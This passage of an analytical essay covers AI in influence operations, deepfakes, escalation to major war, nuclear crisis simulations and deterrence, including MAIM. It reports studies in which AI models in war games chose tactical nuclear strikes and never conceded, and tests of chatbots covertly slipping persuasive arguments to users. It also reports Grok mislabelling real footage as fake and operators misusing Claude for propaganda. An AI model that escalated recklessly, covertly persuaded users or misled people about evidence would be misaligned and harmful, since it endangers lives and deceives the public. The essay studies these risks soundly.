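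The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have moved 21 per cent of voters and the quiet version about 1 per cent, too few to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the quiet group never encountered the argument because the subject did not come up. Those who did still moved much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. People in the quiet group also rated their chatbot as more biased than users of the normal chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

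A foreign propagandist has a harder task than these researchers because he does not control the chatbots people already use and cannot pay thousands of voters to talk to his own. In a hypothetical country of 10 million voters, a hostile state that drew 200,000 of them into a real conversation and changed the minds of a fifth would move 40,000 votes, or 0.4 per cent of the total. This could decide a very close election, but most of the operations above would struggle to hold the attention of 200,000 people. The MEK's use of impersonation suggests one way around this, since people will talk at length to someone they think they know.

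### Whether propaganda destabilises states

Even persuasive propaganda may not weaken a government. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor of a Russian state outlet used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. The claims may have lost her party some votes, but it kept its majority, which was not the result Moscow wanted.

In 2026, Iran may have aimed to outlast the American public's patience. According to a Brookings analysis, exaggerating American losses could help the regime survive a war it could not win militarily. The strategy makes sense, but nobody has shown that the forgeries changed American opinion, which was already divided over the war. Much of the false material, including old footage from Ukraine and clips from video games, was not AI-generated.

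The risk is probably greater in fragile states, where people have few reliable sources and armed men may act on a rumour. The operator in Bangui forged police and defence ministry documents, and also asked Claude to name real people as militants to draw the security forces' attention to them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. A false accusation like this can get someone killed even if it persuades only one commander. Forgeries aimed at leaders in a military crisis can also cause deaths even if they fool only a few people for a short time.

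A government's reaction to an operation can also cause disruption. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had won the round. The court may have been right, but many of his voters concluded that the state had stolen the election. An attacker who only wants citizens to distrust their institutions could count that as a success, even if the videos changed few votes.

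### When genuine evidence looks fake

Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Brookings describes five studies that tested it on more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support among participants who had read about it, but the tactic worked poorly on those who had seen a video. Fake video was much less convincing then, so the finding about video may no longer hold.

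In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was real. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91 per cent distrusted his denial. Many people argued that AI could not imitate overlapping voices and private jokes, which was a good argument at the time but is a poor one now.

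Mohamed also studied reactions to an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. About 82 per cent of the commenters distrusted the post, but only about a tenth of the objections concerned AI. People more often attacked the Israeli presenter who had posted it. Some commenters believed the recording was real and defended what the general seemed to say. Their loyalties seem to have mattered more than skill at spotting fakes. The same people might reject a genuine recording just as quickly if it came from a side they opposed.

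During the Iran war, forged media and doubts about real footage reinforced each other. Posts from one of the networks ISD studied claimed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and received more than 43 million views. When real videos of him appeared, X's chatbot Grok labelled them deepfakes, which fed the rumours. Such videos would normally disprove a rumour of a leader's death, but they did not convince some viewers.

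### Detection and provenance marks

Software can look for traces that AI leaves in an image, but its accuracy varies widely. Lenz, a fact-checking site, cites a University of Florida study in which programs were up to 97 per cent accurate on pictures of faces, while people did no better than chance. The programs performed at chance level on videos, where people were right about two-thirds of the time.

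When most pictures are real, even a detector that is 97 per cent accurate can wrongly flag many of them. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 war photographs are fake and that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake ones. It will catch 485 fakes but also flag 285 of the 9,500 genuine photographs, so more than a third of the photographs it flags will be real. Brookings reports that investigators used supposed detection tools to dismiss authentic images from Iran.

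Provenance marking records where a file came from. Content Credentials attach a signed record of how a file was made or edited, and Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the image. OpenAI uses both in its images, according to a help page cited in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Taking a screenshot is enough to remove an attached record. A hidden pattern is harder to remove, but a state that runs an open-weight model has no reason to add one, so a missing mark does not show whether an image is real or AI-generated. Marking is more useful for showing that something is genuine. For example, a news agency whose cameras sign each photograph can prove when it took a picture. Marking helps much less with a video that a witness films on an old phone.

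Telling viewers that something is fake does not always help. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points whether or not they carried an AI label. Another study, described by PsyPost, found that fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the damage faded within a week. One pro-Iranian network on X got more than 11 million views for an AI-labelled video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv.

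Reach depends so much on accounts and recommendations that platforms could probably achieve more by restricting those than by judging each picture. X removed many of the accounts that ISD studied, but new ones joined the networks. It also announced that it would stop paying users for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without saying so. It finds such videos using metadata, which users can remove, and notes written by volunteers, most of which it never displays.

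## How a small actor's attack could start a larger war

Militias and sanctioned states have attacked major powers many times without starting a war between major powers. Researchers worry about three ways such a war could start. A small actor could pull its patron into a fight with another major power. Many small wars could slowly damage relations between the major powers and speed up their arms race. Or a third party could stage an attack, or forge evidence of one, that a major power blames on its rival.

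### Clients that pull in their patrons

In June 1914 a group of young Bosnian Serbs, armed with help from Serbian military intelligence officers, killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany joined Austria-Hungary. Within six weeks most of Europe's major powers were at war. Historians still argue about how much the assassination mattered, since several governments were willing to fight anyway. But the war would probably have stayed small if no major power had backed Serbia.

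Kempkey and colleagues see a similar danger in several current disputes. Chinese ships harass Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and a serious clash there could oblige the United States to defend the Philippines under a treaty. At least six outside states support one side or the other in Sudan's civil war. China backs Pakistan, while India has grown closer to the United States. India and Pakistan also had rival patrons in their 1971 war, although Kempkey and colleagues describe the current alignment as new. The Soviet Union backed India in that war, and President Nixon, who favoured Pakistan, sent an aircraft carrier towards the fighting, but the superpowers did not fight each other.

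Sometimes a client wants its patron to step in. Apartheid South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and planned to reveal them if it faced invasion, partly to frighten the United States into helping.

AI could make it harder for an armed group's patron to stay out of a conflict the group starts. A militia's self-guiding drone might mistake an American destroyer for a merchant ship, and its operators might be unable to call it back. A patron would also find it harder to disown an attack if the patron's own software had chosen the target.

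### A formula for escalation

Kempkey and colleagues express this danger as a multiplication:

*expected wars = local conflicts × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)*

Involvement is the share of local conflicts in which major powers back opposite sides. Escalation is the share of those conflicts that push the powers towards fighting each other. De-escalation is the share of those escalating conflicts that someone defuses.

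Suppose 10 local conflicts start each year, major powers take opposite sides in 30 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those become dangerous, and leaders defuse 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the other 5 per cent become major wars, the result is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.015 major wars a year.

| Invented case | Conflicts | Involvement | Escalation | De-escalation | Wars per year | One war every |
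|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 67 years |
| More local conflicts | 12 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.018 | 56 years |
| Leaders defuse fewer crises | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 33 years |
| Powers interfere more, but more secretly | 10 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 67 years |

If the probability of de-escalating a dangerous crisis falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the number of wars doubles because twice as many crises go unresolved. If AI even slightly shortens the time for diplomacy, that could therefore raise the risk of a larger war more than a large rise in the number of local conflicts would.

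The last row of the table shows a complication that Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge. Powers that get more deeply involved often work harder to hide it, and secrecy makes it easier for both sides to avoid a confrontation. Deeper involvement can therefore come with less escalation, and the two effects may cancel out.

The result is an expected number of wars per year, because the formula multiplies a yearly rate by probabilities. Kempkey and colleagues call it a probability, which is slightly inaccurate. The difference hardly matters for small numbers, since 0.015 expected wars means roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one. But with 1,000 conflicts a year the formula would give 1.5, which is too high to be a probability.

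They also judge only whether AI will raise or lower each value, without estimating the values themselves. They conclude that proxy conflicts are "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of a major war, possibly by a small amount.

### Why no proxy war became a superpower war

None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to their argument.

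The record rules out a very high risk but not a moderate one. If there were 50 such conflicts and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a superpower war, the chance of avoiding such a war in all of them would have been about 1 in 200. If each had a 2 per cent chance, it would have been better than one in three.

The count also depends on which countries qualify as major powers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years. The Correlates of War project, which maintains a standard dataset of wars, treats China as a major power from 1950. By that definition, the local war in Korea became a war between major powers, though not a nuclear one.

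Kempkey and colleagues explain the record by arguing that the danger was high throughout and that people kept defusing it. They offer two main figures. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. The political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, and found that in 41.4 per cent of them the commitment did not stop the adversary from escalating.

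Neither figure shows that proxy wars nearly became superpower wars. The false alarms came from sensor and computer errors that would have happened even in peacetime, and most of them probably caused little fear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* explains that American command posts routinely held a conference call when sensors detected a foreign missile launch. According to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, there were 3,703 of these calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 148 because the displays seemed to show a possible attack. Only five alarms led to the next level of conference, and none led to the highest level, which would have brought in the president. The 1,152 alarms occurred at a similar rate to the 148 calls, so they were probably the same kind of event.

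Huth's cases go back to the 1880s, long before nuclear weapons. He counts deterrence as having failed when the adversary went ahead against the ally, whether or not two great powers went to war.

There is better evidence that leaders deliberately contained crises. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend the Korean War into China. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the same war, and officials in Washington who knew kept quiet. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, the United States put its forces, including its nuclear forces, on higher alert to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops, and the crisis ended within days.

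These cases support Kempkey and colleagues' view that people worked to prevent escalation, but they give less support to the view that AI would undo that work. The leaders had at least a few hours to decide and wanted to avoid a superpower war. AI might shorten that time, but it would not obviously change what leaders want. The formula cannot distinguish a dangerous period that people managed well from one that was less dangerous than it looked, because a high enough de-escalation rate fits any peaceful record.

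More recent events also suggest that a serious attack does not have to lead to war. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an October 2024 essay, points out that an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers that January without starting a war between the United States and Iran. The two countries did go to war in February 2026, but that war began because the United States chose to attack.

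### Local wars, mistrust and arms races

Kempkey and colleagues' second model covers the gradual effect of many local wars on the risk of war between major powers. It multiplies the usual rate of crises between major powers by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by an "instability effect", which is above 1 if local wars make the world more dangerous. If the major powers had a serious crisis every five years and 2 per cent of those crises led to war, there would be one war every 250 years on average. An instability effect of 1.5 would shorten that to one every 167 years. The effect is hard to measure because there has never been a period without local wars. The historical rate of crises already includes whatever effect they have, so multiplying it by the full instability effect would count that effect twice.

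Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their data begin in 1946. Some local wars change alliances. In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, three military governments expelled French troops and brought in Russian paramilitaries. Armenia turned towards the West after Azerbaijan's 2023 offensive, when Russia was too busy in Ukraine to help. Rivals may then test whether the new patron will keep its promises. AI has played only a small part in this so far, though cheap drones let a new patron offer useful help with fewer troops.

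Governments also learn from other countries' wars which weapons work. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and generals elsewhere will want something similar. If the new weapons seem to favour the attacker, each side has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that local wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less certain that this makes a major war more likely.

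Their caution is justified. Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks in Ukraine result in very heavy losses, which helps the defender and should discourage invasions. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the competition in military AI is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and military spending on it has been fairly low. Arms races are more dangerous between existing rivals such as the United States and China, but those two would probably be building AI weapons whatever happened in Ukraine.

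### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this a catalytic war. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) discussed the idea in an academic journal, but novelists had already written about it. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, the war begins when Albania bombs Naples. Later Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia by mistake.

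In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) used such novels to ask how a war of this kind could start. He wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A mysterious explosion leads to war only if a government decides to fight before finding out who was responsible, and the government has a reason to hurry only if it could lose its weapons by waiting. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike can wait for better evidence. Its rival knows this and can be calmer too. Schelling therefore thought that spending on missile protection reduced the risk of accidental war more reliably than spending on faster warnings, which leaders must decide within minutes whether to believe.

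Few actors seem likely to want a catalytic nuclear war, because fallout and economic collapse would reach almost everyone, including the state that started it. The obvious exception is a group like Aum Shinrikyo that wants an apocalypse. A smaller war between rivals is a more common aim. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs so that she would be free to act elsewhere. They went to war with France the next year, though they had their own reasons. A modern state might likewise want a crisis between two rivals to escalate beyond their control.

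Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revived the idea. He argues that manipulating nuclear states into a war is becoming a more accessible option for a third party than getting a nuclear weapon of its own. In Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomy and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, he describes three fictional routes:

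- An armed group carries out a cyberattack on two rival states, and each believes the other did it.
- A third party floods the internet with false satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move.
- A state hires hackers to plant a forged video of another country's generals plotting an attack in the intelligence systems of that country's rival.

Johnson also gives a real example from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded with a tweet reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the dispute went no further. The episode shows that a crude written story can fool a minister, so better forgeries may not add much. But the minister only posted a tweet, which is far short of ordering an attack.

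### A forged order during a crisis

Suppose gunmen kill 60 people in an Indian city, and India blames a militant group based in Pakistan. Another group, which wants the two countries to fight, releases a forged recording of a Pakistani general ordering nuclear missile units out of their bases, along with altered satellite images of missile trucks on the road. A missile from Pakistan could reach India in less than ten minutes, so Indian commanders do not want to wait until one appears on radar.

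Within an hour, television channels are playing the recording. Software that summarises public information for Indian officers reports several signs of Pakistani preparations, though all of them came from the same forgers. India puts its forces on alert. Pakistan sees this and moves its real missile trucks out of their bases to protect them. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes how, after a false alarm, each side's precautions can seem to confirm the other's fears in the same way. India's own satellites now show trucks on the road, which matches the forged evidence. Indian commanders propose bombing the trucks with non-nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has to decide whether to use its missiles before it loses them.

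Different checks could interrupt this at different points.

| Problem | What could catch it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forged recording | Comparing it with intercepted military messages | May take hours |
| Altered satellite images | India's own satellites | Works only until Pakistan moves real trucks |
| Several reports from one source | An analyst who traces each report back | Software may already have merged them |
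| Pakistan's real precautions | A direct call to explain them | India may not believe the explanation |
| A false missile on a warning screen | A different kind of sensor | Leaves only minutes |

The fear caused by the massacre makes the forgery much more dangerous. Suppose signs like these appear before 90 per cent of real attacks, but also 5 per cent of the time when no attack is coming. In a calm week, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the signs raise it to about 2 per cent. After the massacre, officers might put the chance at 1 in 10, and the same signs would raise it to 67 per cent. If they then checked an equally reliable source and it showed nothing, the chance would fall to 17 per cent, but only if that source were independent of the first.

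Separate sources of information have helped to expose false alarms. On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on the way, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. Data for simulating an attack had got into the live system. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that radar sites detected no missiles and that officers were sceptical from the start because tensions were low. The following June a faulty computer chip made random numbers of missiles appear on the screens. Command posts showed different totals, and the raw data contained no launches (PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*).

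These checks did not prevent every dangerous reaction. During one alarm, according to a declassified account also from the National Security Archive, bomber crews received orders to start their engines within two minutes, although no other command centre had a warning on its screens. During a crisis, the other side might have seen the bombers preparing.

Indian and Pakistani generals have a direct telephone line, which they used to arrange a ceasefire in May 2025. In the hypothetical crisis, Pakistan could call to say the recording was fake, but a guilty government would say the same. Schelling suggested offering evidence as well. Observers already in the country could look at whatever the host invited them to see and report home. The two sides would also need to agree on how to stand down together, since neither would want to relax first.

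On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India did not warn Pakistan immediately, but Pakistan did not retaliate, and two days later India admitted the error. The outcome was less alarming than the theory might suggest, and it probably helped a great deal that the two countries were not in a crisis at the time.

A government can stand firm in a dispute such as that over the South China Sea and still answer a hotline call after an unexplained explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union evidently thought so, since they agreed in 1976 on how to send each other urgent messages about nuclear incidents. Some analysts, however, think that governments worry too much about unintended war. A chapter from the Hoover Institution says there is "no such thing as an unintentional war" and suggests that Washington's interest in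 hotlines may have encouraged China to fly dangerously close to American aircraft. China might exploit American fears in this way.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Officers may ask AI for advice as well as for summaries, so researchers have tested what it recommends. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the two opposing models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once.

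The models could also surrender or make concessions, but none ever did, even when losing. The most peaceful action any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, if models become more aggressive when time is short, they would give their worst advice in the kind of crisis that a forger would try to create.

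Payne also included accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. The opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. Twice, an accident turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choice into all-out nuclear war.

These rates are a poor basis for predicting real wars, because the games had winners and losers and a model playing to win does not risk losing family in a nuclear strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found models less inclined to choose nuclear weapons. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and the model that chose strikes most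 often did so in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

The difference is partly due to the length of the games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on each turn would lead to a strike in about a quarter of games that long. The rest of the difference may be because Payne's models faced an opponent that was also threatening them.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

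Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on scenarios that differed only in the countries involved. Seven chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be a sensible judgement about a weak state with few alternatives, or it may reflect the country's reputation in the models' training data. In the second case, analysts who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might overestimate the danger, and a third party would find it easier to frame North Korea.

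It is less clear how human advisers would compare. In an earlier experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that AI models could be more aggressive than national security experts. All of these studies used models that are no longer the best available, and newer ones may behave differently.

AI might also help prevent a war. It could spot a faulty sensor sooner than a tired officer, or help leaders think through how a rival might interpret an alert. Johnson accepts in War on the Rocks that it could help control escalation. Zatsepina doubts that rivals understand and trust each other's systems enough for this to work. She adds that many past near misses may still be secret, so models learn from an incomplete record. Neither side has much evidence from real nuclear crises, because governments have not said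 how they have used AI in one.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not stop AI from selecting and summarising the evidence that a leader sees before deciding.

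## Deterring and punishing such attacks

A threat of punishment works only if the attacker expects to be identified, has something the victim can take away, and believes the victim would carry out the threat. The victim also has to identify the attacker quickly, because a government that needs seven months to do so may already have blamed somebody else.

### Lieber and Press on nuclear terrorism

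After September 11, American officials feared that a hostile state would secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon, a fear that helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press rejected the idea in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). In their summary of the article, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), they argue that a leader who does not care about retaliation can use his own missiles or special forces, while one who does care would use terrorists only if he expected his role to stay hidden. The danger therefore depends on how often investigators identify the culprit.

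Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press looked at non-nuclear ones. According to Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, researchers had identified the attacker only 40 to 45 per cent of the time. The rate was much higher for deadlier attacks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports Lieber and Press's figures as 40 per cent for attacks with up to four deaths and 73 per cent for those with more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally, the rate was 97 per cent, or 36 cases out of 37.

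With only 37 cases, the true attribution rate could be as low as 86 per cent, though that would still frighten most leaders. Many terrorist groups claim their attacks, which presumably makes the rate higher than it would be for groups trying to hide. In response to a similar doubt, Press said that the United States had firmly attributed September 11 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed it.

Investigators would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. A leader would trust only a group he had worked with for years, and most such groups have just one or two sponsors. In 2013 Lieber and Press thought Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear bomb or enough material to make one. Under the American list of sponsors, North Korea would now count as well, which still leaves only two suspects.

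A sponsor might blame a rogue officer for the attack. Press answered that a leader who relied on this excuse would be risking his life and his country on the hope of mercy from enemies who had just lost a city. Leah raises the harder objection that the material could come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. A threat against Pakistan would not deter such a man directly, but it would give his government a reason to watch him.

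*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) called the prospects for deterring anonymous attacks uncertain, even with better tools for tracing nuclear material. Lieber and Press reply in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that investigators usually solve terrorist attacks with intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies, and rarely need laboratory evidence.

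### Whether the argument applies to AI

Several of their premises weaken when the weapon is software.

| Premise | Nuclear weapon | AI-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| The damage prompts a huge investigation | Certain | Likely only for the worst attacks |
| Few states could have supplied the weapon | True | Anyone can download an open-weight model |
| A sponsor must trust the group it supplies | True, because its survival is at stake | Less true, because the group may need nothing from it |
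| Accomplices leave evidence | Likely | Less likely if AI replaces some of them |

Most cyberattacks kill nobody, so the rate of 40 per cent is probably a better guide to them than 97 per cent. At the lower rate, an attacker who weighs a punishment by its likelihood would have to face one almost two and a half times as heavy to be equally deterred. But a government that threatens a heavier punishment for a smaller attack is unlikely to be believed.

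Shared tools make attackers even harder to identify. Criminals and groups aligned with China have both used the hacking framework ARTEX, so finding it on a victim's computers reveals little about who put it there. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that attackers may be bolder if they expect to stay unidentified, and that uncertainty about the culprit could worsen a crisis between major powers.

A biological attack could kill far more people than a bomb and still be hard to attribute, because investigators might not know whether there had been an attack. Governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, even though it killed millions of people and prompted investigations in many countries.

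The argument is stronger when the sponsor supplies more than software. A state that trains a militia's hackers or gives it a pathogen still needs a group it trusts, and such relationships leave evidence. If the attacker used a hosted model, the provider's records may also help trace the attack.

### What punishment has achieved against North Korea and Iran

Governments have often named North Korean and Iranian hackers, and the results have been poor.

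| Attack | Time until public attribution | Main response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days | Sanctions, then criminal charges in 2018 | Theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 |
| WannaCry, 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months | Criminal charges and sanctions | Much larger cryptocurrency thefts |
| Bybit, 2025 (North Korea) | 5 days | FBI asked exchanges to block the stolen money | Further thefts that year |
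| American banks, 2011 to 2013 (Iran) | Years | Charges against seven men in 2016 | More Iranian hacking |
| Albanian government, 2022 (Iran) | Nearly 8 weeks | Albania expelled Iran's diplomats; the United States imposed sanctions | Another attack within days |

The FBI became much faster at identifying North Korean hackers, so slow attribution does not explain the failure to deter them. North Korea has little foreign trade left to lose, and its hackers can avoid countries that would arrest them. None of the men whom American prosecutors charged over the Sony and WannaCry attacks is publicly known to have stood trial.

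North Korea's helpers abroad are easier to punish, as Christina Chapman's prison sentence shows. Governments can also recover some of the stolen money. In 2022 American authorities and private investigators recovered about $30 million from a North Korean theft worth roughly $600 million. Such measures make theft less profitable even if threats do not deter Kim Jong Un.

The effectiveness of sanctions on companies in a third country depends on that country's government. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, as well as Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. China responded by ordering companies not to comply.

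Force has not clearly worked better. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, US hackers reportedly wiped a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Less than three months later, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in an attack Washington blamed on Iran. Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers in May 2019, but in February 2020 its military said Hamas was hacking soldiers' phones. The 2026 war with Iran is a poor test of deterrence in cyberspace because the United States and Israel did not start it over hacking.

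These cases cannot show which attacks never happened because the attacker feared punishment. Neither North Korea nor Iran is publicly known to have used hacking to kill anyone in the United States or cause a long blackout there. They may have held back because they expected a military response, or they may have lacked the ability. Deterrence probably works better against attacks that might start a war than against theft and harassment, where victims have rarely responded more harshly than the attacker could bear.

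### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial does not require attribution. It also works against groups that welcome retaliation, since a failed attack gives them very little. However, the defender has to keep every likely target protected.

If attackers try to break into 1,000 water plants, and each plant has a 99 per cent chance of keeping them out, they will get into about ten. Raising that chance to 99.9 per cent would cut the number to about one, but if AI then lets the attackers make ten times as many attempts, they will again succeed about ten times. The chance that an attempt succeeds therefore has to fall as fast as the number of attempts rises just to keep the damage from growing.

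*Superintelligence Strategy* points out that many power and water plants can rarely stop for updates, and that some rely on software whose maker has gone out of business. For such plants, it may make more sense to limit what an intruder can do by keeping the controls off the internet, fitting mechanical safety devices and training staff to run the plant by hand.

AI providers can help by detecting misuse and warning governments before an attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and officials, who ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance. It was also among the ten most cost-effective measures. The experts and officials ranked a national AI deterrence strategy first, but that strategy would mainly discourage states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, so it would do little to protect a water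 plant. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, though independent reviewers checked for bias.

AI providers and governments would need to share information with each other. A provider can see that someone is asking about a particular utility's network, while an intelligence agency may know that the account belongs to a foreign spy. In September 2026 OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure companies around the world could share information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Such channels would miss most attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

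### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists worry more about a state building a far more powerful AI system before its rivals than about attacks that use existing AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang discuss "superintelligence", meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that raced to build it could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that a state which expects this will not attempt one.

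They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They describe a series of increasingly violent steps:

- Spying on the project.
- Secret sabotage that spoils the AI's training.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
- Missile strikes on the same buildings.
- Wider hostilities, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

Comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is a little misleading, because nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it has happened, whereas sabotage stops a project before it is finished. MAIM is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, and the threat of punishment comes only at the last step.

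Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage would be hard to prevent. A data centre above ground cannot withstand a hypersonic missile, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build. To reduce the risk of a wider war, they want states to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial services by mistake.

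*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which major powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It treats terrorists and small pariah states as too unpredictable to deter in this way, and proposes keeping advanced chips and models from them instead. This may underrate the leaders of isolated states, most of whom probably do weigh the consequences of their actions. A better reason for leaving these groups and states out is that they have no giant AI project to sabotage. A militia running a downloaded model on a few machines would hardly be hurt by losing them.

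### The objection in *Against racing to AGI*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree in *Against racing to AGI* that states should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people in every field. But they doubt that sabotage would stay limited. A leading project would have strong physical security and could use its own AI to repair flaws in its software. If rivals could no longer hack or secretly sabotage it, they could stop it only with missiles. One state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there.

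Cyberattacks may be weaker than MAIM requires even without these improvements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very few cyberattacks have done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries with skilled hackers. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and methods will eventually let developers build the same systems without huge data centres. They still think deterrence deserves study, because it could buy time and because an uncontrolled race might be just as likely to end in nuclear war.

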